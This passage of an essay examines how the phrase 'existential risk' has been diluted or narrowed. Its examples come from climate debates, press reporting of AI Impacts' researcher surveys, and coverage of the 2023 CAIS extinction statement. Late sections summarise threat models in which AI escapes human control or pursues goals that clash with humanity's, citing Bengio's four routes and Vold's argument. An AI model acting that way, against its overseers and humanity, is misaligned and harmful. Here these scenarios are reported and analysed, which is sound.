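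Linker also doubted that the term fit climate change. He noted that the Black Death killed roughly 75 million of the 400 to 450 million people then alive, a share that would be well over a billion people today. He plainly thought that warming would not deserve to be called an existential threat to the human race if it killed that many and several billion survived. Bostrom would have agreed, provided that the survivors recovered. Linker's main worry, though, was that people stop believing warnings after hearing too many exaggerated ones. That is plausible, but neither he nor the other columnists offered any measurements of it.

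Peter Funt made the same point jokingly in Candid Camera's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* (2022), a column that first ran in The Wall Street Journal. He wrote, "We are, I fear, becoming the boy who cried 'Existential!'" He had found a Barron's headline about Bitcoin's "existential crisis", and Yahoo had described French dressing as having one too, after the Food and Drug Administration decided to scrap the dressing's official definition. Scientific American had used the exact words of Bostrom's term, writing that wildfires were putting giant sequoias at "existential risk". This was another careful use of the relative sense, because the magazine named the tree at risk, and trees can die out.

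Specialists could use the word just as loosely. For the first presidential debate of 2020, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Existential Threat Scorecard* (2020) listed Russian election interference and deepfakes alongside nuclear weapons among the topics for viewers to listen for, though few researchers would expect deepfakes alone to end civilisation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, as Huggel and colleagues noted, academic authors called the disease an existential threat to businesses, livelihoods and occasionally humanity, though many experts agreed that it did not endanger human civilisation.

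Charles Lane published a piece in The Washington Post on 3 May 2023 under the headline "Overuse of 'existential threat' is a crisis of existential proportions". The Canadian writer Rod McQueen, in *Get the word out*, later cited Lane in support and added examples from his own morning paper. One described Canada Post as in "an existential struggle for its very survival". An existential struggle is already a struggle for survival, so the journalist may have felt that the adjective no longer conveyed that on its own.

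### A linguist's defence

In *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the linguist Edwin Battistella responded to a philosopher friend who thought "existential" should refer to questions of purpose and identity, not threats to existence. Battistella cited New York Times headlines such as "Iowa Faces an Existential Crisis" and "Baseball's Existential Crisis". He pointed out that nobody expects Iowa to cease to exist. He argued that the headlines described identity crises and that their writers had extended the idea from people to institutions.

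Battistella argued that specialists always feel this way when outsiders borrow their vocabulary. Scientists dislike hearing a hunch called a "theory". He himself used to make snide remarks about people who used "deep structure", a technical term in grammar, to mean a hidden meaning. He concluded that words shift and that there is little point in getting upset.

This is a good answer to his friend, and to McQueen, who took the philosophical meaning to be the only proper one. It works less well for the technical sense of "existential risk". Linguists lost the use of "deep structure", and Battistella reports that they now say "d-structure" instead. They could agree on a new label because they were mostly writing for one another, but people who want to warn the public about a danger to humanity need a term the public will understand.

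In *Hermeneutical disarmament*, the philosopher Robert Morgan (2024) accepts that most changes in language are harmless, but argues that people lose something when a word for a specific phenomenon changes its meaning and nothing replaces it. His examples include "gaslighting" and "emotional labour". "Existential risk" fits this description better than "existential threat", which never had one specific meaning to lose. Writers who mean only extinction can say "extinction", but English has no other common expression that covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

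Battistella's defence also assumes that readers can usually tell which meaning a writer has in mind. They can when the subject is Iowa or baseball. They might be unsure whether Bitcoin is facing collapse or just an identity crisis, but they won't think that humanity is in danger. The meaning is less clear when a danger affects the whole world, because every sense of the word could then fit. Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, called climate change "the existential threat of our time" without specifying what it threatens. Battistella himself had trouble when President Biden called climate change "a global, existential crisis". He asked whether this was a crisis of the Earth's identity or of human existence, and decided that it could be both.

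Saying who is threatened usually makes the phrase clearer, though it may not be enough. In the vice-presidential debate of October 2020, Kamala Harris called climate change "an existential threat to us as human beings". That made clear who was in danger, but she might have meant that people would die out or that they would have to live very differently. According to Funt, lookups of "existential" in Merriam-Webster's dictionary rose by 8,000 per cent that night. The moderator asked Mike Pence whether he agreed that climate change posed an existential threat, and Pence replied that the climate was changing and that he would follow the science.

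## AI as an "existential threat" in the press, 2012 to May 2023

Newspaper readers encountered Bostrom's term "existential risk" mainly in stories about AI. In the best-known cases, reporters used it to mean only human extinction and left out the other half of his definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People writing about AI were often narrowing the term while politicians were applying "existential" to more and more things.

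### Robots, nukes and the end of the human race

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The name included Bostrom's term, which reporters had to explain to readers who had probably never seen it. The BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied". This conveys the risk of extinction but leaves out the rest of Bostrom's definition. It also omits biotechnology and climate change, which the centre planned to study too. When Wired's British edition profiled the centre in 2017, its headline credited the researchers with saving us from "existential threats", using the more common "threats" instead of the centre's "risk".

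Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI far more capable than people might arise and what might follow, repeated both halves of his definition. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The comparison conveys the size of the danger but not what would be lost, since a nuclear war could destroy a city, a country or conceivably the species.

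Musk used the word itself in October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. The Guardian's headline left out both qualifications. Musk didn't define the term. "Our" suggests that he meant humanity, but he used the older phrase, so he may not have had Bostrom's definition in mind, even though he had recommended the book less than three months earlier.

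Stephen Hawking avoided the jargon when he told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". But his warning doesn't cover Bostrom's scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, the AI does exactly what its owners want, and nobody has to die.

### The question AI Impacts asked

A survey of AI researchers shows this narrowing in more detail, because its original wording and numbers are on record. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17 per cent) between June and August 2022, some of them partial.

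For one question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents had to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, but 48 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it no chance.

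Extinction was only an example in that question, and a respondent might have had something milder in mind. To find out, AI Impacts asked smaller, randomly chosen groups one of two further questions. The first asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5 per cent for the first question (149 respondents) and 10 per cent for the second (162 respondents).

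The second median was higher than the first, but it should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggested that this could be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to the human tendency to find a more detailed story more likely.

The phrase about disempowerment brings the questions close to Bostrom's technical sense of "existential risk", but they don't fully match it. If a dictator used AI to rule the world forever, humanity would have lost its prospects, but a respondent could reasonably decide that humanity had not lost its power, since one human would hold all of it.

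The shortening began at AI Impacts. Its web page put both questions under the heading "Existential risk", then labelled the first "Extinction from AI". Katja Grace, who led the survey, announced the results in a post that described one median as the probability of "x-risk" and the other as that of "human extinction", although the outcome in both questions was identical (Grace, 2022). A commenter suggested picking one term. Neither the word "extinction" nor a footnote linking to the exact wording was likely to help a journalist in a hurry.

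### How it became half of AI researchers

By early 2023 the press was citing the survey widely. AI Impacts' own list of citations includes Bloomberg, Vox, Politico, The Economist and five pieces in The New York Times. One of the five was a guest essay of 24 March by the historian Yuval Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology.

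Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. They wrote that AI Impacts had surveyed over 700 "top academics and researchers", and that half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)".

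The essay kept the second half of the question in brackets. Its aeroplane comparison, which is the part people remember, left that half out because nobody survives the crash. In a talk that same month, Harris and Raskin also left it out, telling their audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent or greater chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI.

The mention of control shows that the talk's figure was the 10 per cent median from the second question, which 162 people had answered, so the "half" was about 80 people. AI Impacts had chosen the 162 at random from its respondents, so their answers can be fairly good evidence of what the other 576 thought, but they are weaker evidence about the 83 per cent of researchers who never replied. The essay also left out the words about control and referred only to risk "from future A.I. systems", which is closer to the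 first question. The median answer to that question was 5 per cent, so no more than half of those respondents can have answered 10 or above.

The essay's "half" might instead have been rounded up from the 48 per cent who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Many more people had answered that question, but it did not ask about disempowerment and mentioned extinction only as an example. Either way, the sentence in the Times matched a number with the wrong sample or the wrong wording.

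Leaving out disempowerment matters more than any of this. A person's probability for "extinction or disempowerment" must be at least as high as their probability for extinction alone, and may be far higher. Someone who saw a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance that humanity would survive but permanently lose control of its future would have answered 10 per cent. Reporting that answer as a 10 per cent chance of extinction overstates the person's estimate tenfold. The press therefore reported an upper limit on how likely respondents thought extinction was as if it were their estimate.

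This is the opposite of dilution. Calling late buses "existential" teaches readers to expect less from the word. Reporting that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction gives readers a more frightening claim than the researchers made, without telling them about a second kind of catastrophe.

### A larger survey and the same shorthand

AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results beside those from 2022. The 2023 survey included a new, third version of the extinction question, with a time limit.

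| Outcome | Answers in 2022 | Median (mean) in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median (mean) in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", if machines come to outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% (14%) | 2,704 | 5% (9%) |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
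| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |

The question about losing control again had the higher median, this time with about four times as many people answering, so chance is a less likely explanation than it was in 2022. The wording probably affects the answers, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these figures. Grace and colleagues cited a much more extreme case, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of some other unlikely events.

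The paper's abstract refers to outcomes "as bad as human extinction", but the section on these questions is titled "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" News sites followed the section title. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by reporting a 5 per cent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This left out disempowerment and attached the 5 per cent median to loss of control, which was the subject of a different question with a median of 10 per cent.

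IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quoted the question in full, then described 5 per cent as the mean answer. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority of very worried respondents pulled it up. AI Impacts had kept its wording short and accurate in a Twitter post, which DailyAI reproduced, by writing "human extinction or similar" rather than just "human extinction".

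Critics of the survey mostly had other complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and she suspected that those who responded were more junior, or keener to have their opinions heard. AI Impacts could partly check the second suspicion. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent. Committed worriers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though we still don't know how the ethics researchers would have answered.

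Grace herself later came to agree with the complaint about wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025, she explained that her team had made the question broader than extinction because they cared about any outcome that was effectively the end of humanity, not only those in which "literally every homo sapiens is dead". As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent stands for literal extinction. She thought there was some evidence that the share was low, because respondents had written in about other dangers and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. That evidence is thin, but she wrote that if many respondents had something other than extinction in mind, shortening the result to "risk of extinction" could be misleading.

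Some researchers have kept shortening it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the result of the time-limited question as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", then warns that people use "doom" to mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. So journalists aren't solely to blame for the extinction-only sense. A reporter who checked the headline against an academic paper could easily have found the same mistake.

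Others have kept the wording. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the first question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the original in full before comparing the answers. The median before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not typical. Researchers put the survey question to 241 AI language models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). "Existential risk" in that title summarises the question better than "extinction" would have.

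The 2023 results have no direct successor, as AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published its findings when Grace wrote the FAQ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, so AI Impacts' respondents may not have had Bostrom's definition in mind when they answered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The word "catastrophic" in the headline doesn't specify whether humanity would recover.

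### "AI risk", but to whom?

Readers of the survey stories at least learned that humanity was in danger, which they may not have learned from much of the other news about AI in the same months. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall (eight American, five British and five Indian), then extracted the 49,120 sentences that named AI.

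The researchers used frame semantics, which treats a sentence as a small scene with roles to fill. "Teachers warned parents about chatbots" is a warning scene in which teachers are the speaker, parents the audience and chatbots the topic. A language-processing program labelled the scenes in every sentence, and the researchers picked out those to do with danger. Because the labels record the role each thing plays, the researchers could count more than the word "risk" alone.

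The label "being at risk" applies only if the sentence names the thing in danger, as in "millions of jobs are at risk". "Risky situation" applies when the sentence names a source of danger, as in "AI is dangerous", even if it names no victim. After the launch, the share of all the scenes labeled "being at risk" rose to 1.39 times its earlier level, the share labeled "risky situation" rose to 1.87 times, and warnings tripled.

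Ryazanov and colleagues read this as a sign that the risks in AI news were becoming "undirected". This evidence is only indirect, since a sentence with the second label can still name a victim. But they also read samples of the text and found more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explanation. Two people then independently sorted 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the sample by one person's count, and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's.

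The rest of the increase in danger sentences came mostly from specific worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The researchers didn't count uses of "existential", so their results can't show which sense of the word was becoming more common. They also left out The New York Times and The Washington Post because of their paywalls. The habit they found, of leaving out the victim, would make any sense of the word harder to recognise, since "AI poses an existential threat" leaves out the victim too.

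### The pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The main text warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but didn't use the word "existential". The second phrase is closer to Bostrom's permanent loss of potential than anything Musk or Hawking had said in 2014. The New York Times headline quoted only "Profound Risks to Society", leaving out humanity, so this time the headline was milder than the source.

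On 1 May the same newspaper reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google so that he could speak freely. In the headline he warned of "Danger Ahead", a phrase that covered several worries he raised in the interview: false images and text flooding the internet, the loss of jobs and, further off, a threat to humanity. A few days later he told Reuters that AI might prove a "more urgent" problem than climate change. Readers had spent four years hearing people argue about whether climate change was existential, so they could have understood the comparison in very different ways. At the end of the month Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which explicitly named extinction as the risk.

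## How the press reported the extinction statement of 30 May 2023

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, is one sentence long. Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", according to CAIS, should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and its examples of those risks are pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which Hinton signed, doesn't contain the word "existential," but most of the reporters who covered it on 30 May 2023 used the word. Because they all started from the same short text, it is unusually easy to see what they changed and whether CAIS had given them a reason to.

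### Why CAIS chose "extinction"

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that his group had deliberately avoided "existential risk". He said the phrase would have made the sentence a Rorschach test, because it "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people". CAIS didn't want anyone to think it was warning about damage to the economy. He said many of those involved also worried about other risks, but they settled on "risk of extinction".

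By 2023 an organisation that works on these dangers had replaced the technical term "existential risk" with "risk of extinction" when it most wanted the public to understand. The new wording left out the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers outcomes that humanity survives, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

Others continued to use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. The title of Heaven's June article, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, used the phrase that CAIS had avoided. When the blogger Jonathan Low (2023) reposted the article, he retitled it *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Both versions include Hendrycks's explanation of why the terms differ.

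The statement is short because Hendrycks wanted signatures from people who agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about which dangers were most likely and what to do about them. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Kevin Roose of The New York Times, because that "dilutes the message" (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

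More than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived the next day also lists Toby Ord, Katja Grace, the three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had compared AI to an aeroplane that might crash.

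The one-sentence statement had to leave a lot out for so many people to sign it. CAIS didn't say how likely extinction was, when it might happen or how AI would cause it. It also didn't explicitly say whose extinction it meant, though Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he was talking about humans.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". In it, Hendrycks warned that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence", and separately listed misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks. He presumably meant something much milder than the disempowerment AI Impacts had asked researchers about, which was as permanent and severe as extinction. The release's headline also made a claim that isn't in the statement, that the risk of extinction from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear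 War".

### The headlines

Nearly every headline writer kept the word "extinction". Roose's headline had "risk of extinction" in quotation marks, as did the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) and *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) from DW, the German public broadcaster. NPR's report, which MPR News ran in Minnesota as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, left out the quotation marks. The BBC's headline, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, had much the same meaning.

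The Associated Press ran the strongest headline, *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), on a story of a few paragraphs. AP's full report had a milder headline, *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, which the Utah station KSL kept.

Several headlines included the comparison with nuclear war. The Spokesman-Review in Spokane ran the Washington Post's report as *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). In Fortune, Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (2023) used the phrase "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Popular Science was openly sceptical, writing in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that the warning "might be more of the same hype".

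Only ABC in Australia kept the grammar of the original. The headline of Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* went on to say this risk "should be a global priority". CAIS's sentence recommends what the world should work on, and the other headlines turned it into a claim about what AI might do. This was a reasonable inference, because nobody asks governments to reduce a risk they think doesn't exist. But those headlines presented the risk's existence as news, when the signatories, with at least one exception, had taken it for granted.

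The security expert Bruce Schneier, who in 2015 had listed intelligent robots among the threats to humanity, signed the statement and was surprised by the headlines. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk to take seriously but not to panic over. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

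The reporters had read the sentence more accurately than he had, but his mistake was easy to make in 2023. Covid-19 had killed millions of people without endangering the species, so anyone who thought of it when they read "pandemics" might have taken "extinction" as a strong word for a very bad disaster.

Some critics thought the press was competing to frighten people. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI coverage, quoted the Center for Data Innovation's complaint that media panics become "a game of one-upmanship". Time's 12 June cover, "The End of Humanity", is a good example, but most of the 30 May headlines are not. The alarming word, "extinction", came from CAIS, and AP's full report had a milder headline than its short one.

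### Ten reports compared

The table shows how the reports described the danger, with wording found only in a headline marked as such.

| Report | "Existential"? | Comparison with pandemics and nuclear war | Danger placed in future systems? | How might extinction happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times (Roose) | "Existential threat to humanity" | "On a par" | Yes, "might one day" | No route; went on to propaganda and lost jobs |
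| Washington Post, in The Spokesman-Review | "Existential threat to humanity" | "On par with nukes" (headline) | By implication | AI becomes sentient and tries to destroy humans |
| BBC | Supposed "existential" threat | Said that CAIS had compared the risk to nuclear war | Yes, in quotations | Weapons, misinformation, surveillance, dependence on AI |
| AP, in KSL | Only when describing other people's views | Statement's own words | Yes, not "GPT-4 or ChatGPT today" | Systems "that get out of control" |
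| NPR, in MPR News | No | Statement's own words | Yes, but "soon" | AI takes control or destroys the world |
| Fortune (Bove) | "Existential risks" | "On par" | Yes, perhaps in 20 years | Superintelligence at odds with human interests |
| ABC Australia (Vincent) | "Potential existential threat to humanity" | "A global priority like" (headline) | Not clearly | No route |
| Popular Science | "Potential existential risks for humanity" | Statement's own words | Not clearly | No route |
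| Los Angeles Times | No | Statement's own words | Not clearly | Chemical weapons, disinformation, dependence, loss of control |
| DW | "Existential threat to humanity" | Statement's own words | Yes | Four ways an AI's goals could clash with ours |

Eight of the ten reports used "existential", and none used it as an intensifier. Most of the eight wrote "to humanity" or "for humanity" after it. Fortune did not, but its opening sentence was about "humanity's survival", so readers knew what was in danger.

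"Existential threat to humanity" is a fair paraphrase of "risk of extinction". It makes explicit that humans are the ones who might go extinct, which the statement left implicit, and it means the same as Hendrycks's "threat to human existence" in the press release. Someone who knew Bostrom's definition, which also covers permanent tyranny, might wonder whether the signatories were warning about that too, but few newspaper readers would.

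The paraphrase brought back some of the vagueness that CAIS had tried to avoid. When Grist asked its Twitter followers about climate change in 2020, only about half took "existential threat" to mean that humans could die out. Reporters who kept "extinction" left less room for doubt. But nearly all those who wrote "existential" quoted the statement in full within a few lines, so their reports did not dilute its meaning.

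The wording spread quickly. MeriTalk, a trade site for government technology, opened its story with almost the same sentence as The New York Times. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told reporters that people would be concerned by reports that AI "poses existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars". He didn't say whose existence was at risk. If "like" introduced examples, an existential risk could be a disaster as survivable as Covid-19. The CAIS statement didn't use the word "existential" or present pandemics as an example of existential risk, so the meaning had broadened between the statement and Sunak's remark.

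### From "alongside" to "on a par"

CAIS used "alongside" to make a claim about priorities, putting AI on a list of problems that deserve the world's attention without ranking them. "On a par" means that two things are equal, but readers have to guess in what respect. AI and nuclear war might be equally likely, equally deadly or equally urgent, and any one of these can be true without the others.

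Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people and some new disease had a 10 per cent chance of killing 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases, so a government that looked only at that figure would give the two dangers equal priority. Bostrom would give AI much higher priority, because only AI could cause extinction and humanity could recover from the disease.

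Roose wrote that AI "should be considered a societal risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", which is close to a claim about priority. Fortune wrote that AI poses threats to humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and pandemics, which compares the dangers themselves. Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, made the same change. USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* went furthest, claiming that AI's risk of "killing off humankind" could equal that of nuclear war or a pandemic such as Covid-19. That is a claim about probability, which nobody at CAIS had made, and the comparison is odd because a pandemic like Covid has almost no chance of killing off humankind.

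Reporters were only partly to blame for this. CAIS had already turned the list into a comparison of dangers in its own headline, "on Scale with Nuclear War", and a journalist on a deadline could reasonably assume that CAIS knew what it meant. USA Today's version is harder to excuse, since neither CAIS document gives a probability.

The change also gave critics a claim that was easier to rebut. The Washington Post quoted Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, who said the harms from AI were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". Wu spoke the week before the statement came out, so he can't have been replying to it. His point counts against the claim that AI is already as harmful as nuclear weapons, but it doesn't settle whether governments should start working now on a future danger.

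### Filling in the missing story

CAIS's statement didn't include an explanation of how AI might cause extinction, so reporters had to supply one. Roose next described fears that chatbots would spread misinformation and propaganda or eliminate millions of white-collar jobs. He then wrote that some people expected "societal-scale disruptions" within a few years, and that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining how that would happen". Nothing in this is false, but a hurried reader could conclude that the experts were worried about unemployment.

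Metro, a free British newspaper, may have replaced the extinction warning with the economic one that Hendrycks wanted to rule out. In a comment below Schneier's post, Clive Robinson quoted the print edition: "The experts are worried about the threat to jobs posed by the machines". The sentence apparently went on to say that they were not worried about machines making up their minds to kill us. Robinson could not find it in the online version, and this account assumes he copied it correctly.

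The BBC used a list of "possible disaster scenarios" from the CAIS website. In these scenarios, AI helps people build chemical weapons, misinformation destabilises society, regimes use AI for surveillance and censorship, or people become as dependent on machines as the humans in the film *WALL-E*. CAIS had written the list to cover the risks of AI in general, and the Los Angeles Times introduced it that way. The BBC put it just below a headline and an opening sentence about extinction.

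Some of the scenarios the BBC listed would not cause extinction. The humans in *WALL-E* are helpless but alive. A regime that censored everyone forever would not kill them all, though it would be a clear case of what Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe. The BBC's list therefore unintentionally fit the technical meaning of "existential risk" better than its headline did. The BBC never told readers that some of the scenarios would end humanity's prospects but not its existence, and CAIS's general list would not have helped its reporters distinguish the two.

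Describing the debate, Washington Post reporters wrote that a growing group of people in AI feared a scenario in which "the technology grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans in some way". The statement does not mention sentience, the capacity to feel. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, told AP that an AI need not be self-aware, or even set its own goals, to threaten humanity. He thought scientists had been slow to speak out partly because they didn't want people to think they were talking about conscious machines.

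Some reporters asked CAIS or read further. For CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, Hendrycks explained by email that malicious people could use AI to design biological weapons deadlier than any natural pandemic, or deliberately release an AI that tried to harm humanity. DW first pointed out that CAIS had named no particular risk, then summarised four possibilities that Bengio had described:

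- Someone could order an AI to do harm.
- Someone could give it a badly specified goal, which it would then misinterpret.
- An AI could adopt intermediate goals of its own that served the task but cost humanity too much.
- Competition between AIs could favour selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals.

Bengio's list explains how an AI might come to act against people but not how it would then kill all of them, so even DW's readers did not get a full account of how AI could cause extinction.

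### Mistakes that CAIS did not cause

A few reporters made errors that didn't come from the statement or the press release. The Washington Examiner's *Industry leaders warn of extinction risk posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) opened by saying that the signatories wanted to stop the threat of extinction "via nuclear war". This made nuclear war the way AI would cause extinction. An AI could conceivably start a nuclear war, but the statement lists AI and nuclear war as separate risks.

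In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, published in Entrepreneur, Bova (2023) reported that journalists and policymakers were among the signatories. CAIS's introduction to the statement mentions both groups, but only as people who were discussing AI's risks. A few policymakers did sign, including the congressman Ted Lieu, so the article was wrong about journalists and right about policymakers only by accident.

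Popular Science put "extinction crisis" in quotation marks and told readers that AI's leading minds had proclaimed "we are facing" one. CAIS had used neither phrase. The magazine's wording turned a risk that a future system might cause extinction into a crisis already under way, and the quotation marks made the change look like the signatories' own.

In a milder case, NPR opened by reporting a warning that AI could "soon" be smarter and more powerful than us and that it was time to impose limits. Hinton had told NPR in an interview that such AI might be only five years away, but CAIS gave no date and proposed no limits.

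Zahn (2023) wrote of "mass extinction" in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, for ABC News in the United States. Biologists use that phrase for the loss of a large share of the world's species, as when the dinosaurs died out. He probably meant only that everyone would die, and CAIS had added to the ambiguity by leaving out the word "human".

### "I still struggle to see how"

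Critics also noticed that the route from AI to extinction was missing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, told Heaven, "I still struggle to see how AI can lead to our extinction." In 2015 he had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but by June 2023 he said he was keeping an open mind and talking to people to learn more. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for existential risks from AI than there had been in 1950, and compared talk of them to ghost stories.

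Heaven found an answer in a 2017 paper co-written by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement. The paper argues that people might build a machine that can outsmart every other intelligence, that they might be unable to control it, and that it might do things they don't want. If all three happened, the machine could do anything, including wiping out humanity, and nobody could stop it.

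This shows that the idea of extinction from AI isn't nonsense, but it gives no reason to think extinction is likely. Anyone who wants to rank AI with nuclear war needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood. Vold herself accepted part of this criticism, writing that arguments about unprecedented events must be theoretical and that guesses about when such events might occur are subjective. Bostrom had taken the same lack of precedents as a reason to act early.

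Hendrycks also questioned the assumption that only an all-powerful machine could be so dangerous. He had studied how AI models behave in situations unlike those in their training, and he thought a system could be disastrous because it was broken. He told Heaven that a system which found "alien solutions" to the goal people had set it would "take us for a weird ride".

The objection to the statement is correct, but CAIS had a good reason for not saying how AI could cause extinction. Krueger said he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk", and a sentence about bioweapons or runaway superintelligence would have lost the support of people who found that scenario unconvincing. The omission also left each newsroom to choose its own scenario, and some chose job losses or sentient machines, which CAIS was not warning about.

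Heaven's article shows how loosely those stories could use the word "existential". He said that a new classification of AI risks by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch covered "existential risks", and gave as an example a popular chatbot that tells millions of people to drop out of college. That would be a serious social problem, but hardly anyone would expect it to cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

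### Whose interests did the warning serve?

Other critics asked why the heads of AI companies would warn that their own products might kill everyone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender wrote that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" they are distracting people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of public information. She recommended acting like the characters in the cartoon Scooby-Doo, who unmask fake monsters.

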